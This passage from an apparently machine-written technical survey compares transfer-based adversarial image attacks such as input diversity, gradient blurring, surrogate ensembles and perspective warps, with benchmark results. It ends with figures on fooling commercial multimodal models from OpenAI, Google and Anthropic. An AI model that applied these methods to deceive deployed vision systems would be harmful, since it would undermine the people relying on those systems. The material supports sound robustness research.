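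Flatness and transfer may also have a common cause in the surrogate itself. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) reviews earlier work on this. In 2018, Wu and colleagues found experimentally that examples transfer worse when the surrogate's loss is locally uneven. In 2021, Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on transfer that depends on the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients. When gradients are similar, a change that raises the surrogate's loss is more likely to raise the target's too, and smoothness keeps the linear approximation of the loss accurate over the whole change.

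A smooth surrogate cannot have sharp peaks. If the curvature never exceeds L in magnitude, the loss falls by at most ½Lr² within a distance r of a smooth peak. An attacker who switches to a smoother surrogate therefore gets flatter maxima, even if transfer improves for another reason, such as more similar gradients.

In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) derive a different bound and use it to challenge the belief that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. Even so, their own attack penalises the average gradient norm near the example, according to Zheng and colleagues' comparison. The disagreement is therefore more about whether flatness is enough than about whether to seek it. Flatness clearly isn't enough by itself, because a photograph that a network classifies correctly with near certainty usually lies in a flat region of the loss too.

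Zheng and colleagues' comparison also shows that seeking flat maxima does not always beat simpler methods. With five surrogates and ε = 4, MI-FGSM averaged 30.1% over the 31 targets after ten steps. MEF also averaged 30.1%, PGN reached 34.5%, and RAP, which ran for 400 steps, reached 25.4%. RAP's settings may have been poorly suited to the smaller perturbation budget. Still, if flatness were the main cause of transfer, an attack designed to find flat maxima should not transfer worse than MI-FGSM. To isolate the effect of flatness, researchers would have to compare adversarial examples of the same photograph that have the same perturbation size and surrogate loss, and differ only in how flat the loss is around them.

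## Transforming the image and changing the surrogate

Besides adding random noise, an attacker can resize, shift or fade the image before computing the gradient, or keep the image and vary the surrogate network. These attacks keep I-FGSM's iterative update but change the loss it maximizes. If building an adversarial example is like training a network, using more surrogates is like collecting more training data, and transforming the image is like data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same pictures.

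*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives one objective for all the transformation attacks:

maximise over δ the average over T of J(T(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here T is a random transformation. The attacker needs an adversarial example that still raises the surrogate's loss after the transformation.

### Random resizing and padding

The diverse inputs method (DIM) was the first of these attacks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, start from the observation that simple transformations often make adversarial examples harmless. At each step, DIM transforms the image with probability p and leaves it alone otherwise. The transformation enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels, then adds a border of zeros, placed at random, to bring it to 330.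 The update is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇J(T(xₜ), y)))

Each pixel of the enlarged image is a weighted average of nearby original pixels, so backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to the original image. DIM therefore needs only one gradient per step, like I-FGSM.

Xie and colleagues used ε = 15, α = 1 and p = 0.5 on 5,000 images. The table shows their results averaged over four surrogates and all twelve pairs of ordinary networks.

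| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on ordinary targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 57% | 24% |
| I-FGSM | 99% | 16% |
| I-FGSM with DIM | 99% | 37% |
| MI-FGSM | 99% | 41% |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 99% | 65% |

DIM more than doubles I-FGSM's transfer with the same number and size of steps. The gain probably doesn't come from a larger total change to the image, because random transformations should make the gradient signs less consistent from step to step and so make the total change smaller. Combining DIM with momentum improves transfer more than either does alone. But on networks trained to resist attack, DIM without momentum had an average success rate of only 7%, about the same as FGSM.

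Raising p to 1, so that the surrogate never receives the untransformed image, improves transfer further but lowers success on the surrogate. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but neither worked as well as resizing and padding.

### Smoothing the gradient

The translation-invariant method (TIM) averages over shifted copies of the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed it for targets with defences, which they found rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. The attack maximises

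sum over i, j of wᵢⱼ·J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

where Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and larger shifts have smaller weights wᵢⱼ. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, this would take 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step.

To avoid this cost, the team assumes that the gradient has nearly the same value at each pixel position whether or not the image has moved. Backpropagation through the shift moves each gradient back by the same distance, so the 225 gradients become shifted copies of a single one. Their weighted average is a blurred version of it:

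g̃ = W ∗ g

where W is the table of weights and ∗ is convolution, the operation behind ordinary image blurring. If three neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 4, −2 and 4, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The middle pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbours.

The assumption doesn't follow from translation invariance, although the paper justifies it that way. If shifting an image never changed the loss, the gradient would shift with the image. Moving it back would then recover the original gradient, and the average would have no blur. The team checked that the average loss barely changes for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this is weak evidence about the gradients. TIM probably works because blurring removes fine detail from the gradient, not because it accurately imitates shifted copies.

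TIM's results fit this explanation. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, blurring raised MI-FGSM's average success rate against eight defences from 14% to 30%. Several of these defences remove noise from the image or compress it, which damages fine detail more than coarse patterns. Blurring also raised FGSM's success rate from 12% to 25%. FGSM takes only one step, so part of what limits transfer must already be present in the first gradient.

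The evidence that TIM helps against ordinary networks is mixed. Dong, Pang and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel for these networks and report better results in most cases. But in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding TIM to MI-FGSM lowered success on four of seven ordinary targets.

### Fainter copies

Lin and colleagues introduced the scale-invariant method (SIM) in the same paper as NI-FGSM. It averages the loss over m copies of the image with smaller pixel values:

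(1/m)·[J(x, y) + J(x/2, y) + J(x/4, y) + …]

Scaling dims the copies but leaves their dimensions unchanged. With the usual m = 5, the attack computes five gradients per step, and the faintest copy has one-sixteenth of the original pixel values. Lin and colleagues found that the average loss stays steady for scale factors between 0.1 and 1.3, so the faintest copy, at about 0.06, is outside the range their test supports.

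This idea is called "model augmentation". Running a network f on a transformed image T(x) is the same as running another network, f′(x) = f(T(x)), on the original. Just as data augmentation creates extra training examples, a transformation that roughly preserves the loss creates an extra surrogate without the need to train another network.

A useful transformation leaves the image recognisable but changes the gradient, so it must not preserve the loss too well. If J(x/2, y) equalled J(x, y) for every image x, the two would have the same gradient, and averaging the gradients would change nothing. In the 2026 benchmark, SIM raised MI-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.2%, while DIM reached 71.0% with a fifth as many gradient computations.

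In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) tested 46 transformations and found that transfer mostly improved as they combined more of them.

### Combining transformations with noise

Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS) extends the idea of free surrogates. Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* that the target lies in a neighbourhood of the surrogate within the space of all functions a classifier could compute. An attacker can't easily sample these functions directly, so OPS constructs neighbours of the surrogate f by applying a transformation to its input, giving f(T(x)), and by adding a fixed perturbation to its input, giving f(x + n).

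Tao and colleagues give pseudocode for a version that combines OPS with their decaying step sizes. Each step works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient at the current adversarial image.
2. Draw several random perturbations n.
3. For each n, draw several transformations T and compute the gradient of J(T(x + n), y).
4. Average all these gradients, and add the normalised result to the running sum of MI-FGSM.

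A step with A perturbations and B transformations for each takes A·B + 1 gradients. If A and B are both 10, a step takes 101 gradients and a ten-step attack takes 1,010.

OPS combines averaging gradients over nearby noisy images, much as VMI-FGSM does, with a form of DIM that uses many transformed copies per step. Adding noise to the image can therefore be interpreted as seeking a flat maximum or as sampling slightly different networks, and we cannot tell from success rates alone which interpretation is right.

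OPS transfers very well. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested it with a ResNet-50 surrogate and seven targets, four of them vision transformers or close relatives. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and relates them to one another, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across it. OPS had an average success rate of 92%, compared with 42% for MI-FGSM. On ConViT, the transformer on which MI-FGSM did worst, OPS raised the success rate from 13.7% to 82.7%.

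The argument about neighbourhoods explains this result only in part. Any two functions are neighbours if the neighbourhood is large enough, and OPS samples only networks that share the surrogate's weights. The papers also disagree about computation. Guo and colleagues report that OPS needs less computation than earlier attacks and performs better, while Liang and colleagues say that such methods typically need far more computation than a single transformation.

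### Changing the perspective

Liang and colleagues' own method, the perspective-invariant attack (PIA) of August 2026, warps the image as if the camera had moved. A pixel at (u, v) goes to

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

The warp has eight degrees of freedom, given by the numbers h. Four corners with two coordinates each determine h, so PIA moves the corners at random, by up to 30% of the image's width or height, and solves for h.

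When all four corners move independently, they form a parallelogram only about once in 70,000 draws, and only a parallelogram gives a simpler warp, one without perspective. PIA therefore chooses at random among four kinds of warp.

| Probability | Corners chosen at random | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Four | Full perspective warp |
| 0.3 | Three, with the fourth completing a parallelogram | Rotation, stretching or slanting |
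| 0.2 | Two opposite corners of a rectangle | Resizing and shifting |
| 0.1 | One, with the others moving equally | Shift only |

At each step, PIA averages the gradients of 20 warped copies of the image and passes the result to MI-FGSM. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, its average success rate on the seven targets was 80%, compared with 54% for DIM. PIA's extra gradients may account for part of this lead, since DIM computes only one per step. Another table in the paper lists 58% for MI-FGSM with PIA on the same targets, although the 80% also comes from an attack based on MI-FGSM. Adding PIA to OPS raised the average success rate by one percentage point.

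More varied distortions do not always help. In a test on ConViT, warps without perspective reached 41.3% and perspective warps 49.3%. Two methods flexible enough to bend straight lines reached only 37.5% and 23.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that unconstrained bending disrupts the gradient's direction. This fits the requirement that a transformation should change the gradient but leave the object recognisable.

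### Several surrogates at once

An attacker with several networks can combine their outputs in three ways. Let network k have logits lₖ, probabilities pₖ and weight wₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

| What the attacker averages | Loss to maximise |
| --- | --- |
| Logits | Cross-entropy of the combined logits, Σ wₖlₖ |
| Probabilities | −log Σ wₖpₖ(y) |
| Losses | −Σ wₖ log pₖ(y) |

In the paper that introduced MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues compared averaging the networks' logits, probabilities and losses. They attacked three of four networks together and held out the fourth as the target. Averaging logits gave the best transfer for every attack and every held-out network. For I-FGSM with Inception v3 as the target, the success rates were 72.1% for logits, 62.7% for probabilities and 63.1% for losses.

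They suggest that logits preserve finer detail about each network's output. The formulas point to another possible reason. Writing the combined logits in terms of probabilities gives

logit loss = average loss + log Σ over classes c of Πₖ pₖ(c)^wₖ

The last term is zero when all the networks output the same probabilities, and negative otherwise. Suppose two networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.1, so the average loss is 2.3. If both give "orange" 0.85 and "lemon" 0.05, the logit loss is also 2.3. If one network has those two probabilities swapped, the logit loss falls to 1.6. Averaging logits therefore steers the attack towards images that all the surrogates put in the same wrong class, and another network may be more likely to make the same mistake.

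The next table shows the results of the held-out test with averaged logits, ε = 16 and equal weights. Its second column gives I-FGSM's best result with a single surrogate from the same three.

| Held-out target | I-FGSM, best single surrogate | FGSM, three surrogates | I-FGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, three surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 37.8% | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
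| Inception v4 | 22.8% | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.7% | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

The effect of adding surrogates is some of the clearest evidence that I-FGSM overfits its surrogate. With one surrogate, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 24% on other networks, compared with 29% for FGSM. With three, I-FGSM averaged 58% and FGSM only 40%. The extra surrogates helped I-FGSM, the stronger optimiser, about three times as much as FGSM. This is what we would expect from overfitting, because the surrogates act as training data, and fitting training data closely does less harm when there is more of it.

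Other explanations fit less well. I-FGSM overtook FGSM without making larger changes to the images. Even the best single surrogate did far worse than the larger set, so the improvement did not come merely from including one surrogate that happened to resemble the target. But the test does not show that I-FGSM gets stuck in poor local maxima, because combining networks may instead bring out the part of the gradient that they share.

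The reversal was smallest on ResNet-152, the target least like the mostly Inception-based surrogates. It was also incomplete when Dong and colleagues used six surrogates and limited the Euclidean length of the change. In that test, the one-step attack did better than the iterative one on four of seven held-out networks, including all three trained to resist attack. This may be because the one-step attack made a larger total change, as in the single-surrogate tests with this limit.

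Combining surrogates can help even when they all differ from the target in the same way. Liang and colleagues generated images using four convolutional networks together and tested them on four transformer-type targets. DIM's success rate on these targets averaged 54%, compared with 28% to 32% when it used any one of the four surrogates. PIA's averaged 86%, compared with 61% to 66%. Transforming the image evidently does not replace adding real networks.

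### Altering a single surrogate

Training or finding several good networks can take a lot of resources, so some attackers alter the one they have. The attack by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier masks unimportant parameters, using a Taylor approximation of the loss to estimate each parameter's importance. To first order, setting a parameter w to zero changes the loss by |w·∂J/∂w|, so parameters for which this value is small are candidates for masking. Other researchers use partially trained surrogates because their loss tends to be flatter.

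*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the surrogate's intermediate features, the values its inner layers compute. The noise varies the network from step to step without requiring extra gradients. Ghost networks also vary the surrogate, by randomly disturbing its shortcut connections and switching off some of its units.

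Bilevel-minimax adversarial transfer (BMAT), also from August 2026, changes the surrogate's weights during the attack (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026, *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*). It alternates between changing the image to raise the surrogate's loss and updating the weights to lower that loss on both the altered and the original image. Changes to the image that the surrogate can quickly learn to resist therefore stop being useful. BMAT uses the result to find a good starting perturbation, then restores the original weights and runs an ordinary iterative attack from there.

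The table gives average success rates on ten targets from Liu, Guo and Gao's tests with PGD and a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Change to the surrogate | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.4% |
| Ghost networks | 14.8% |
| Noise in the features | 18.4% |
| BMAT, without a second network | 18.9% |
| More weight on gradients through shortcut connections | 21.5% |

BMAT's gains are modest, but they do not come simply from running longer, since PGD reached only 13.7% with 40 steps. BMAT also improves stronger attacks. A slower version that keeps adapting the weights to the end raised the average for MI-FGSM with DIM from 39.5% to 49.3%, but took almost five times as long to run.

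Liu, Guo and Gao also tested adapting the weights on its own, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene. With a convolutional surrogate, adapting the weights slightly weakened the attack on every other convolutional network but strengthened it on both transformers. The unadapted attack apparently exploited features that convolutional networks share with each other but not with transformers.

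### Texture in the surrogate's gradient

Several papers from 2026 examine what an attack overfits to, and their main candidate is fine texture. An input gradient contains low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, and high frequencies, which change from one pixel to the next. *Season* measured the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in this gradient and found 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a vision transformer. The paper argues that convolutional networks favour local texture while transformers favour overall shape, so an attack that follows a ResNet's gradient risks overfitting to texture.

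*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) goes further and treats high frequencies as "surrogate-specific noise". Before each sign step, its attack splits the gradient into waves with a discrete cosine transform, multiplies each by

(1 − d)^p

and converts the result back into a gradient. Here d runs from 0 for a constant pattern to 1 for the finest one, and p sets the strength of the filter. With p = 1, a wave halfway up the scale loses half its strength.

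*Season*'s results suggest that not all of this fine detail is noise, since it helped attacks on another convolutional network. In its tests, the attack with TIM's blur fooled ResNet-101 on 75.2% of the images, compared with 90.4% for MI-FGSM, while both fooled the vision transformer on 29.3%. *Season*'s own method keeps the texture but processes it separately and directs more of it to the background. Adding this method to TIM raised the success rate to 93.0% on ResNet-101 and 40.4% on the transformer.

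The size of *Season*'s benefit is also uncertain. It averaged 6.6 points over eight attacks in the main test, but most of this came from three attacks. In a second test with five surrogates and two perturbation budgets, it ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6 and averaged about one point.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* attributes poor transfer to the surrogate's "local gradient characteristics", a broader but less specific explanation than texture. None of these accounts identifies a fixed set of features that belongs to the surrogate alone. Texture that helps fool another ResNet may help little against a transformer, so which features count as overfitted depends on the target.

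## How the attack and its fixes compare under one test

Most of the success rates above come from papers that used different networks, images and settings, so they are hard to compare. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests about a hundred attacks under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs, a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 16 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of size 1.6.

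The targets are seven ordinary networks and five defences. Four of the networks are vision transformers or close relatives. One defence is a network trained on adversarial examples. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three try to clean the image before a network classifies it.

### Scores on twelve targets

The means in this table are recalculated from the individual scores in Wang and colleagues' paper. They exclude the surrogate, which the paper's own averages include. The gradient counts are based on each attack's usual settings, and the count for OPS assumes ten perturbations with ten transformations each.

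| Attack | Gradients per image | Surrogate | Seven networks | Five defences | All twelve targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1 | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 10 | 98.7% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 400 | 98.7% | 75.7% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
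| MEF | 200 | 99.3% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | about 1,000 | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

The printed averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which I-FGSM fools on nearly every image. I-FGSM therefore trails FGSM by only 2.6 points in those averages, but by 7.0 points on the twelve targets alone. Success on the surrogate also barely predicts transfer in this test. All seven iterative attacks fooled ResNet-50 on at least 98.7% of the images, but their mean success rates on the targets range from 22% to 90%.

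Of the seven ordinary networks, ViT, a standard vision transformer, was the hardest for both I-FGSM and OPS to fool. It misclassified 7.5% of the I-FGSM images and 90.6% of the OPS images, though both attacks used the same ResNet-50 surrogate and the same budget. The surrogate's gradients therefore contain enough information to fool a very different network, but I-FGSM uses little of it.

DIM and OPS change the input and run on top of MI-FGSM, while PGN and MEF change how the attack computes its gradient. An attacker can combine the two kinds, so the table does not rank the ideas behind them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise against directly comparing attacks from different categories.

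The ranking also depends on whether the attack is targeted. L2T, which picks a combination of transformations at each step, transferred less well than OPS in the untargeted test. In targeted attacks with 300 steps, however, L2T made the seven ordinary networks output the chosen class for 78% of the images on average, compared with 24% for OPS.

### Mistakes the attacks did not cause

The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the targets misclassify the unaltered photographs. This omission matters most for the adversarially trained network, whose error rate was 40.0% after FGSM, 39.7% after I-FGSM and 40.6% after MI-FGSM.

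Most of the roughly 40% success rate on the adversarially trained network is probably ordinary error. Replacing I-FGSM with GI-FGSM, which starts with a full running sum, raised the success rate from 5.9% to 25.1% on one of the image-cleaning defences, but only from 39.7% to 40.8% on this network. Most targeted attacks also scored 0.3% or less on it, which fits this explanation because an ordinary mistake rarely matches the class the attacker chose.

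The lowest error rate after any untargeted attack was 38.4%. The error rate on clean images is unlikely to be much higher, since attacks seldom make a network more accurate. Suppose the network misclassifies 38 of every 100 clean images, and still misclassifies them after an attack. Of the other 62, I-FGSM would have fooled it on about 2 and OPS on about 23. For OPS that is 37%, much less than the reported 60.9%.

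Randomised smoothing seems to have a similar floor, at about 26%. Without these two defences, the mean falls to 19.4% for I-FGSM and rises to 95.5% for OPS, and the order of the eight attacks stays the same. Even the 7.5% for I-FGSM on ViT may be mostly ordinary mistakes, so the benchmark does not establish that I-FGSM caused any of ViT's errors.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in an earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, by using 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of their main networks classified correctly.

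### Equal steps are not equal computation

All the iterative attacks in the table took ten steps, but a step of OPS can require a hundred times as much computation as a step of I-FGSM. The gains are not proportional to the computation. Adding random resizing to MI-FGSM raised its mean by 12.5 points without any extra gradients, whereas variance tuning raised it by 15.7 points with 21 times as many gradients. MEF did better than PGN with half as many gradients.

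Gradient counts also leave out other computation. DRA, an attack that first trains the surrogate further so that its gradients more closely follow the data distribution, averaged 85.8% on the twelve targets. The training takes the most computation, but the attacker does it only once, not for every image. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation attacks use.

*SoK* gives an example in which the better attack depends on whether both get the same number of steps or the same amount of time. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, MI-FGSM with DIM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch of images. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than a third attack, Admix, took for 40 steps.

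A fixed number of steps can also suit one target but not another. On an adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rate of one attack in *SoK* peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end of the run. This result resembles classic overfitting more closely than Dong and colleagues' step test does, because all the measurements come from a single run.

The benchmark's small steps may also lower I-FGSM's success rate, which was 17.7% on Inception v3, compared with 34.8% in Zhang and colleagues' test with more and larger steps. The two tests differ in other ways, so the number and size of the steps may not explain the whole gap.

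However, running I-FGSM for more steps does not fix its poor transfer. Li and colleagues ran it for 100 steps of size 1 with ε = 8, so the steps could total more than twelve times the budget. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it fooled the other nine networks on only 12.2% of the images on average. ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates they tried for I-FGSM, so a poor choice of surrogate does not explain the low rate.

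### What a cheap combination achieves

Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of momentum and input changes. The best one takes its momentum from PI-FGSM, which looks ahead along the previous gradient. At each step it also adds random noise to the image, drops some patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the result. It makes only one altered copy per step, so it needs the same number of gradients as I-FGSM.

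With a ResNet-50 surrogate, this raised the average success rate from 12.2% to 64.3%. Averaged over all ten surrogates, the rate rose from 8.4% to 57.6%. The images, perturbation budget, number of steps and number of gradients were all the same, so this is one of the fairest measurements of how much the transfer of plain I-FGSM can be improved.

The choice of momentum hardly mattered once the input transformations were in place. The best combinations with MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM all averaged between 57.5% and 57.6%, although the three attacks differ widely when tested alone. Adding more transformations did not always help. Including SIM's faded copies in the winning combination lowered its average to 56.9%.

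PGD, with its random start, usually transferred slightly worse than I-FGSM. TIM handles shifts by blurring the gradient, but Li and colleagues moved the image itself because this worked better.

### Newer attacks and older baselines

Several later methods in the 2026 benchmark do not beat VMI-FGSM (2021). Wang and colleagues cite AI-FGTM (2022) and AdaMSI-FGM (2024) as examples. Excluding the surrogate model, the mean success rates of these two attacks are 31.0% and 34.9%, compared with 48.8% for VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original papers contain unfair comparisons.

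Comparing AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM with VMI-FGSM is not quite fair, because VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step and they compute only one. Against attacks that also compute one gradient per step, AI-FGTM still falls short of MI-FGSM's 33.1%, and AdaMSI-FGM only matches NI-FGSM's 35.0%. AdaMSI-FGM replaces the sign function to make the attack converge, so its small lead over MI-FGSM is further evidence that convergence does little for transfer. It also fits poorly with the benchmark's conclusion that faster convergence goes with better transfer.

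Among methods that transform the input, DIM, from 2018, also scored higher than MaskBlock, from 2025, averaging 45.6% against 36.9%. DIM computes one gradient per step, while MaskBlock hides one block of the image at a time and accumulates the gradients.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the ideas behind newer attacks explain their success. They compared variance tuning with an attack that averages the same number of gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the averaging attack transferred better on average. They ran the same comparison for the penalty on pixel interactions, this time averaging over copies with random patches of the perturbation removed, and the averaging attack again transferred better.

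The second result weakens what looked like the best evidence that interaction between pixels harms transfer. Much of the penalty's benefit may have come from averaging gradients over incomplete perturbations. The result does not affect the finding that attacks with less interaction tend to transfer better.

Transfer also depends on which points the gradients are averaged over. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compared three ways of choosing 20 nearby points per step. Random points gave an average success rate of 63.7% on eight target networks, and points along the sum of the gradients computed so far in that step gave 58.8%. Their own method, GGS, chooses each point in the direction of the gradient at the previous one. It reached 79.9%, 16 percentage points more than random sampling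 with the same number of gradients.

An improvement can also disappear when it is combined with a stronger attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Li and colleagues obtained these average success rates for DRA.

| Surrogate | With I-FGSM | With the best combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained further by DRA | 51.5% | 48.9% |

DRA quadruples I-FGSM's success rate but lowers that of the better attack, which uses input transformations. A paper that tested DRA only with I-FGSM would show a large improvement that an attacker using good input transformations would not get. DRA's high score in the 2026 benchmark has the same limitation, because the benchmark by default tests such methods with MI-FGSM and untransformed inputs.

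The choice of networks can also reverse conclusions. Plain I-FGSM transferred best from ResNet-50, but the winning combination transferred best from ViT-B, a vision transformer. Li and colleagues also found clear differences between three surrogates that share ViT-B's architecture but were trained differently. They write that testing only on ResNets and Inception networks, as many earlier papers did, would have led to different conclusions.

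### From the optimiser to the target

Researchers often leave out the standard resizing and cropping that many networks apply to each image before classification, so some tests overstate transfer. When Li and colleagues included this step, the average success rate of I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%.

Some papers also test adversarial examples with fractional pixel values. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving each example as a PNG or JPEG file before testing it. JPEG compression is a harder test than rounding, since it undid many iterative attacks in the 2016 experiments.

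A network's name does not fully identify it either. The current default ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues report that they are more robust than the old ones. Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked networks that differ in robustness. *SoK* adds that easy tests can hide differences between attacks, because nearly every attack succeeds, and recommends including smaller budgets, targeted attacks and adversarially trained targets.

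### Current multimodal models

Iterative attacks on surrogates also transfer to commercial multimodal models, which take both images and text, but the results vary widely. Niu and colleagues built adversarial examples on three ImageNet networks together and tried them on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models classified 79.2% of the clean images correctly, 74.7% after MI-FGSM, 56.8% after PGN and 47.5% after GGS. MI-FGSM barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, which went from 77.1% to 77.0%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports targeted attacks on ten newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, with ε = 16 and 300 steps. An attack counted as successful if the model described the altered image much as it described the attacker's chosen image. The average success rate was 36.2% for an attack from 2025 and 77.1% for the paper's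 own attack. On six of the models, halving the budget cut the new attack's success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. Newer models can also be harder to fool. In *A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026), attacks that altered both an image and its caption succeeded 61% to 73% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 18% to 50% on two small GPT-5 models.
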